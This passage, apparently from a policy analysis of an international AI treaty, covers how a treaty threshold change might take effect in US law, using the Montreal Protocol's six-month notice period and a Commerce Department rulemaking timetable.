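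The minimum and the required finding would show that Congress had made the main policy choice itself. The treaty should also give governments time to act. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol normally take effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. If the AI treaty used the same delay and notice went out on 1 March, the new threshold would apply from 1 September. On the timetable above, the Commerce Department's rule would be in force 11 weeks before then. If the Secretary rejected the change, the United States would be in breach unless the treaty let a party opt out by objecting within the six months.
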